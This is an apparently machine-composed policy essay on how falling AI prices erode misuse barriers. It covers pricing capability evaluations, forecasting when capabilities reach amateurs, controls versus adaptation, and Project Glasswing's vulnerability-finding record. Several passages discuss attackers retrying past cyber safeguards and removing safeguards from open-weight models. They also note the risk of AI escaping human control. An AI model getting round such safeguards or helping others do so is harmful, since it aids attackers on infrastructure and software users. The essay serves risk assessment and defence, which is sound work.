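Setting the threshold in dollars of training cost would make this worse. In June 2025, New York's legislators passed a version of the state's RAISE Act that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. It also covered copies distilled from such models, but only if making the copy cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's. Under the June wording, every fall in the price of computing would have put some copies outside the law, even though they were as capable as before. A threshold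 on the cost of misuse has to trigger action when the cost falls below it.

Two existing processes could take price into account, although neither depends on it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. California's technology department must recommend changes to the state law's definitions every year from 2027.

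### Writing the price down

The simplest improvement is to attach a dollar figure to each test result. An assessor who reports that a model took over a simulated network in three of ten runs would add that each run cost up to $85 on a given date, with a given model and set of tools. The token count should go beside the price, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when the price changes. Companies already publish such figures for favourable results. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra had solved ten long-standing maths problems for about $2,000 of tokens each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

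Testing at one budget reveals little about attackers with more or less money, so the next step is a capability curve, which gives the success rate across a range of budgets, as AISI has done with tokens. Assessors also need the cost per success, which can give quite a different impression of the same danger. Suppose two models both cost $2,000 per success on average. An attempt with the first costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time, while an attempt with the second costs $2,000 and always succeeds. Someone with $1,000 can make ten attempts with the first model, for a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40), but can't afford a single attempt with the second.

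An assessor should also record what the job cost without AI. If a criminal can already hire a person to do it for $500, a model that does it for $400 changes little. OpenAI already compares AI with older tools when it chooses which risks to track, and this would extend that comparison to cost.

Safeguards also change the price of misuse, so assessments should report that price with and without them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If tries were independent and cost the same, an attacker would need about 12 tries to get one request through with Astra and 2.4 with Sol, so each success would cost nearly five times as much with Astra. Token prices falling five- to tenfold a year would cancel that increase in eight to 12 months. The estimate is crude, since a refusal usually costs less than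 a completed task and repeated refusals can get an account closed, but it allows a safeguard and a price cut to be compared in the same units.

A dollar figure is more useful when readers know who could afford it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a usable scale. Written to help companies prevent theft of their models, it sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, each with a typical team, duration and budget. The table's last column adds to RAND's figures the number of runs each budget would buy at $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened simulated network.

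| RAND category | People and time | Budget for one operation | Runs at $168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | 5 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 59 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | About 5,900 |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state bodies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | About 59,000 |
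| 5. Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | About 6 million |

The categories would need adapting, because attackers in RAND's higher tiers also have staff, infrastructure and years of preparation that can't be bought quickly, and a person who wants to misuse a chatbot may have none of these.

Anthropic already uses RAND's work to address the theft of model weights. For models that could help create novel weapons, it recommends that the whole industry protect weights to roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand most attacks in RAND's fourth category. An assessor could apply the same attack categories to misuse by stating, for each one, the chance that an attacker with that budget would succeed.

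*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the same problem in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything that gets the actor there, and most actors already have some of the rungs, such as money, materials, staff or expertise. Musheno wants evaluators to state which actor they mean and what that actor already has, and wants agencies that buy frontier models to require a new assessment after a material change in a model's performance. The commentary does not list price among the things to measure, but price fits this framework because a price cut lets people with less money reach the same gate with the same model.

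### A date for looking again

Once an assessment includes a price, it can also include a forecast. If a capability costs C0 per success now, starts to matter at C1, and gets cheaper by a factor of f each year, the time until it matters is

t = ln(C0 ÷ C1) ÷ ln(f) years

In an invented example, a capability costs $2,000 per success in December 2026. The assessor judges that it will matter at $100, because an amateur with RAND's lowest budget of $1,000 could then expect ten successes. The price has to fall 20-fold. If it falls fivefold a year, that takes ln(20) ÷ ln(5) = 1.86 years, or about 22 months. If it falls tenfold a year, it takes about 16 months. The assessor could therefore write that the capability is likely to reach amateurs between spring and autumn 2028.

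Those dates are less certain than they look. A fall from $2,000 to $100 would take more than five years at the 1.7-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for weak models. It could take about ten months for a capability that had just appeared, if its price fell 66% a quarter at first and the fall slowed steadily to 32% a quarter after two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest.

| How fast the price falls | Price after six months | Time to reach $100 |
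|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year | $1,530 | 5 years 8 months |
| Fivefold a year | $890 | 22 months |
| Tenfold a year | $630 | 16 months |
| 66% a quarter at first, then slowing | $280 | 10 months |

A single review at 16 months would therefore come six months too late in the last case, and in the first there would be little to review. It would be better to measure the price again after six months, see which row it is closest to, and use that row to set the next date. The review also has to leave time to act. If stronger safeguards take six months to build and the price is falling tenfold a year, the decision to build them has to come by about the tenth month, when the price would still be about $300.

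Some events should trigger an early review. An 80% price cut, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Luna, would lower the cost of the invented capability from $2,000 to $400 in one day, as much as a year of steady fivefold decline. A new model that needs far fewer tokens or an open-weight model that reaches the same score has the same effect. An assessor could promise a new review whenever the lowest known cost per success halves, whoever provides the model.

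While a company pauses new releases, its models already on sale can still get cheaper, and other companies can still catch up with them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

The schedule would require few new procedures. Anthropic already reports every three to six months, and adding prices to its reports would take a page. The EU Code has its own six-month rule, but it exempts models that have not changed. That exemption would have to be removed, or a large price cut would have to count as a change.

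Deciding what to do on the review date is harder. If the cheap model belongs to the company doing the review, the company can strengthen its safeguards, check customers more carefully or require users to apply for access to the dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber skills. If a rival or an open-weight developer offers the cheap version, the company achieves little by restricting its own model. The most useful response may then be to warn likely targets, such as software maintainers or banks, while an attack is still expensive.

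### Objections to dollar figures

The list price is the right number to record, even when it is subsidised, because attackers pay it too. It is an unreliable measure of cost, though, since companies may sell below cost, give away free usage or change prices overnight. A threshold based on list prices would therefore move for reasons unrelated to danger. This is a reason to publish token counts beside prices and to use the cheapest provider, including companies that host open-weight models. Because a subsidised price may go back up, a crossed threshold is better treated as a reason to look again than as a permanent verdict.

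Someone using another person's account or a stolen model pays nothing, just as the Taliban captured night-vision headsets instead of paying $3,000 for them. An assessment based only on price would miss theft and understate the risk. The threat model needs a separate entry for theft, which records the effort of stealing instead of the price. Price still affects how many people can attack without stealing anything, and how much each of them can do.

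Frontier companies can easily afford to test with large token budgets. Running AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks five times each with 50 million tokens would use up to 24 billion tokens, or about $20,000 at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI spends far more on the monitoring it now requires for training its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing they use, according to Constantin. Cost is a bigger problem for universities and small governments, and for tasks that need billions of tokens per attempt. Those testers could run many cheap tests and a few expensive ones, then extend the curve to larger budgets with a stated margin of error. If a government tester can't afford a budget, most amateurs can't afford it yet either, though a state can.

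Price is also only one barrier to misuse, and often not the one that limits it. In the biology trial, the price of AI advice would have been the wrong thing for an assessor to track. A dated price trigger therefore makes sense only where AI accounts for a large share of the total cost or replaces most of the other inputs. Scanning blockchain contracts meets this condition, and personalised scams probably do too. For a biological weapon, the date would be little more than a guess.

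A precise figure can also mislead. The $100 in the worked example came from an assumed budget and an assumed number of attacks. Somebody else might have chosen $500, which would bring the date forward by about eight months if prices fall tenfold a year. Stating the figure openly at least lets people argue about it. A phrase such as "low-resourced actor" also relies on a guess about money, but two experts can agree on the phrase while imagining budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred.

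Published figures could help attackers too. A table of success rates by model and budget would show a criminal which model offers the best value and how much to spend before giving up. Irregular and AISI found that this stopping point makes a large difference. Model prices are already public and a criminal can learn the rest by trying, but the table would save a novice money. AISI has published the cost of its runs without instructions for carrying them out, which seems a reasonable limit. For the most dangerous capabilities, a company could publish only the RAND tier that can now afford an attack and give the exact curve to regulators and outside reviewers. Anthropic already allows itself to remove information from its public Risk Reports if others could use it to cause harm, but it must disclose that it has done so.

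## How long restrictions hold as costs fall

A government that expects a dangerous capability to reach amateurs in 16 months can use that time to try to keep it from them for longer, or to prepare so that an attack does less damage. It can do both, but people who study AI misuse disagree about which should be the main plan.

### The case for nonproliferation, and a reply

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues in part for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists much as governments guard nuclear weapons materials. Officials would track advanced chips to keep them from spreading unnoticed, companies would secure the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make the models less likely to help with an attack.

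*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner of Georgetown University, sets out the reasoning for such policies in five steps. AI is getting better at coding and science. Those skills could eventually make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. There are enough terrorists in the world that somebody will try. Society cannot yet reliably stop such attacks, and a single one could be catastrophic. So the only way to manage the risk is to keep the models from spreading. Toner broadly accepts the first four steps but rejects the conclusion.

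The objection is that the abilities that worry Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, are fixed capabilities. To restrict frontier models, regulators can concentrate on the few companies that can afford enormous clusters of chips, but to restrict a fixed capability, they have to watch more and more people and machines as costs fall.

Toner imagines that the uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) instead compares AI with climate change, in which many separate actors gradually add to a shared risk.

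Toner instead proposes treating the adaptation buffer as a deadline. Once a frontier model has shown what criminals will soon be able to do, governments and companies know what to prepare for. They could help power and water companies improve their security, build new defensive tools into common software and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological threats, they could stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

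Some restrictions fit this plan. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, because this lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also helps, since defenders can start preparing before the capability arrives. Toner thinks the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to having this ability.

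Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure companies could turn out to be very hard to reform. The argument also leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, which Toner is less confident society could adapt to. And it does not apply to policies aimed at frontier AI. Export controls cannot stop someone from setting up eight graphics chips in a basement, but they could limit how many countries or companies can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

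When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two and time for defenders to prepare, which is close to Toner's position. The disagreement is sharper over harms for which no defence could be ready in time. If an engineered disease could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine, each extra month of scarcity would matter a lot. Toner shows that the scarcity will probably not last, which is a reason to plan for its end but not to give it up early.

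### How much time a control buys

Suppose a control makes a capability m times as expensive to acquire, and the price would otherwise fall by a factor of f each year. The price then reaches any given level later than it would have without the control, by

delay = ln(m) ÷ ln(f) years

| Effect of the control on the price | Price falling 1.7-fold a year | Fivefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
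| Three times as expensive | 25 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Ten times as expensive | 52 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 times as expensive | 104 months | 34 months | 24 months |

Doubling the delay requires squaring the factor by which a control raises the price. If prices fall fivefold a year, a control that makes something ten times as expensive delays access by 17 months, and a 34-month delay would take a hundredfold increase. The formula may also explain why export controls on the best night-vision tubes lasted so long. If the price of a product hardly falls, f is close to 1, ln(f) is close to zero, and even a modest control can hold for many years.

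Sytsma's RAND framework also includes the people who enforce the control. As costs fall, more actors can afford the capability, but the authorities are willing to let only some of them have it, so the number of actors they have to stop and the cost of stopping them both keep growing.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Twelve actors want a capability that costs $10 million, and the government approves ten of them. Each year, the price falls fivefold and the number of actors who want the capability grows fivefold. The government has $100 million a year to spend on enforcement. It can investigate each unapproved actor for $500,000, or use a monitoring system that costs $30 million a year plus $20,000 per actor.

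| Year | Price | Actors to stop | Cost of separate investigations | Cost with the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 2 | $1 million | $30 million |
| 1 | $2 million | 50 | $25 million | $31 million |
| 2 | $400,000 | 290 | $145 million | $36 million |
| 3 | $80,000 | 1,490 | $745 million | $60 million |
| 4 | $16,000 | 7,490 | $3.7 billion | $180 million |

Separate investigations exhaust the budget after about 21 months, while the monitoring system exhausts it after about 42. Tripling the price with an export control would add eight months in either case. The monitoring system's longer duration fits Sytsma's advice to invest in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. But a system that can watch thousands of people cheaply is also the kind of intrusive control that Toner warns about.

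In Sytsma's model, a regime of controls fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. The regime in the invented example fails because the price keeps falling, many actors value the capability at less than its starting price, and each extra actor costs a lot to stop. These are the causes in the example, not a list of Sytsma's conditions. A government can slow the fall in price a little and look for cheaper enforcement, but it has much less influence over how many people want to do harm.

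Sytsma expects controls to work for only a limited time, which governments should use to build defences and restrict the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm. Those inputs, such as synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, may stay scarce after the models have spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already suggested that limits on computing may delay people's access to a capability but not prevent it.

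### A head start for defenders

Anthropic created an adaptation buffer on 7 April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and kept the model from everyone else. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let maintainers of important software find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

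Within about a month, the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. The table's May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the company's public count. The November figures come from the count Anthropic (2026) published that month.

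| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or describe harmless flaws and will never lead to a patch. But patched flaws remain a risk to people who haven't installed the patch.

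VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws, with 15 added since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix. The larger number is the better measure of patching, though neither includes what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

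VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But attackers are less likely to exploit a flaw that defenders find first and fix quietly, so a successful head start for defenders would also produce a low number.

Checking and fixing a flaw has become harder than finding one. In May, high-severity and critical flaws took about two weeks to patch on average. By convention, researchers publish the details about 45 days after a patch. A flaw reported on the first day of Glasswing could therefore have been patched and made public by early June. Most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to review the flaw. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws by November, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports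 more slowly.

Sending reports without review leaves maintainers to check them. By October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive them all. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later lowered its totals because many reports described the same flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the common data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he had received. Of these 34, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones.

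Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so at least some of the defensive work in those months did not depend on early access to the restricted model.

### When everyone else caught up

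The length of the buffer depends on what counts as wide availability. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Customers who wanted to misuse GPT-5.5 still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

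The speed was surprising, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on a combined set of cyber benchmarks. One explanation, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes to AISI, is that models increasingly gain hacking ability as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently. Holding back one model can't lengthen the buffer much if rivals reach the same ability while trying to build models that program better.

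Open-weight models took longer. In July, AISI had measured their lag at four to seven months but warned that this did not show whether they would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which they later did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model performed about as well as Mythos Preview's successor on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had introduced the successor in June, and Moonshot AI released its model in October and the weights in November. An open model had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview by November, seven months after Glasswing began.

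In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The first open model to match the newer version of Mythos came out a little earlier than that.

| Who could use a model of roughly this ability | When | What limited misuse |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic chose the users |
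| Anyone who rented GPT-5.5 | By 30 April 2026 | OpenAI's safeguards |
| Anyone with enough computing power | November 2026 | Users can remove the safeguards |

Anthropic widened access to its models as its safeguards improved. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, blocked cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. From August, customers could also have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

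### Can stronger models protect everyone?

Pilz and colleagues suggested that defenders could use leading developers' stronger models against attackers with weaker ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the buffer. AISI's latest tests suggest that leaders keep some advantage. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI called its hardest simulated network, while neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest one.

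Finding flaws with a stronger model before a weaker one can find them works best for software like Firefox, which has paid staff to fix the flaws and an easy way to send the fixes to users. Once users have installed the patch, finding the flaw with a weaker model no longer helps an attacker.

Finding flaws protects a system less when repairs are incomplete. Suppose a system has ten flaws that an attacker's model could find, and any one is enough to break in. If the owner closes each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are closed is only about 35% (0.9^10). Raising the probability to 99% gives about 90%. A better model can find all ten, but somebody still has to install the repairs, and a neglected hospital computer or an abandoned open-source project may have nobody to do so. Flaws can also remain in blockchain contracts that their developers cannot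 edit.

The claim has less support outside software. A stronger model might design a vaccine sooner, but trials and manufacturing would still take time. A developer also can't send out an update that stops people from believing a cloned voice.

Besides access to the strongest models, defenders lack volunteers' time to decide whether patches are safe. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid out in credits for using Claude. The credits help with writing patches, which many Glasswing partners already use the model for, but they don't directly pay for volunteers' time, which is scarcer. If maintainers come to trust patches that AI has both written and tested, the backlog could shrink quickly. For now, the low cost of finding flaws helps an attacker, who needs only one that works, more than it helps a volunteer with hundreds of reports to read.

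### Reducing the harm instead of the spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. It sorts measures by when they act. They can discourage a harmful use, stop the use from doing damage, or limit the consequences of the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, these could be prosecuting the gangs responsible, patching the software, and keeping paper records and backups so that treatment can continue. Backups help even when the attacker used a flaw that defenders hadn't found, so they don't depend on defenders having a better model than the attacker.

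The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society dependent on a few points of control that might fail. They also doubt that a model can judge misuse from a request alone, because a request for a persuasive email may serve marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, such as in email filters and software security.

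Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully. Slow adoption gives society time, but it also slows defenders. A hospital may need months of approvals and testing before it replaces an old system, while a criminal can download and use a model without anyone's approval. The Glasswing figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on where the work lies, since most of it has been in patching, but they are also evidence against assuming there will be plenty of time to do it.

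Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that keeping advanced models from bad actors may also divert money and political effort from patching and resilience, and may leave a few companies and US agencies with too much power. The US government has already issued an export-control order suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later reversed its ban on Fable 5. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a loss of trust around the world and says the defence contractor Palantir responded by recommending open-weight models. If customers follow that advice, the restriction will have enlarged the market for models that no developer can control.

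Even when the strongest models have open weights, most people cannot run them at home. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just loading it would take about 90 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent servers, and the companies that rent them out could check their customers or watch for signs of an attack. Such checks would probably stay effective longer than an attempt to recall the weights, but they would weaken as smaller models reached the same ability.
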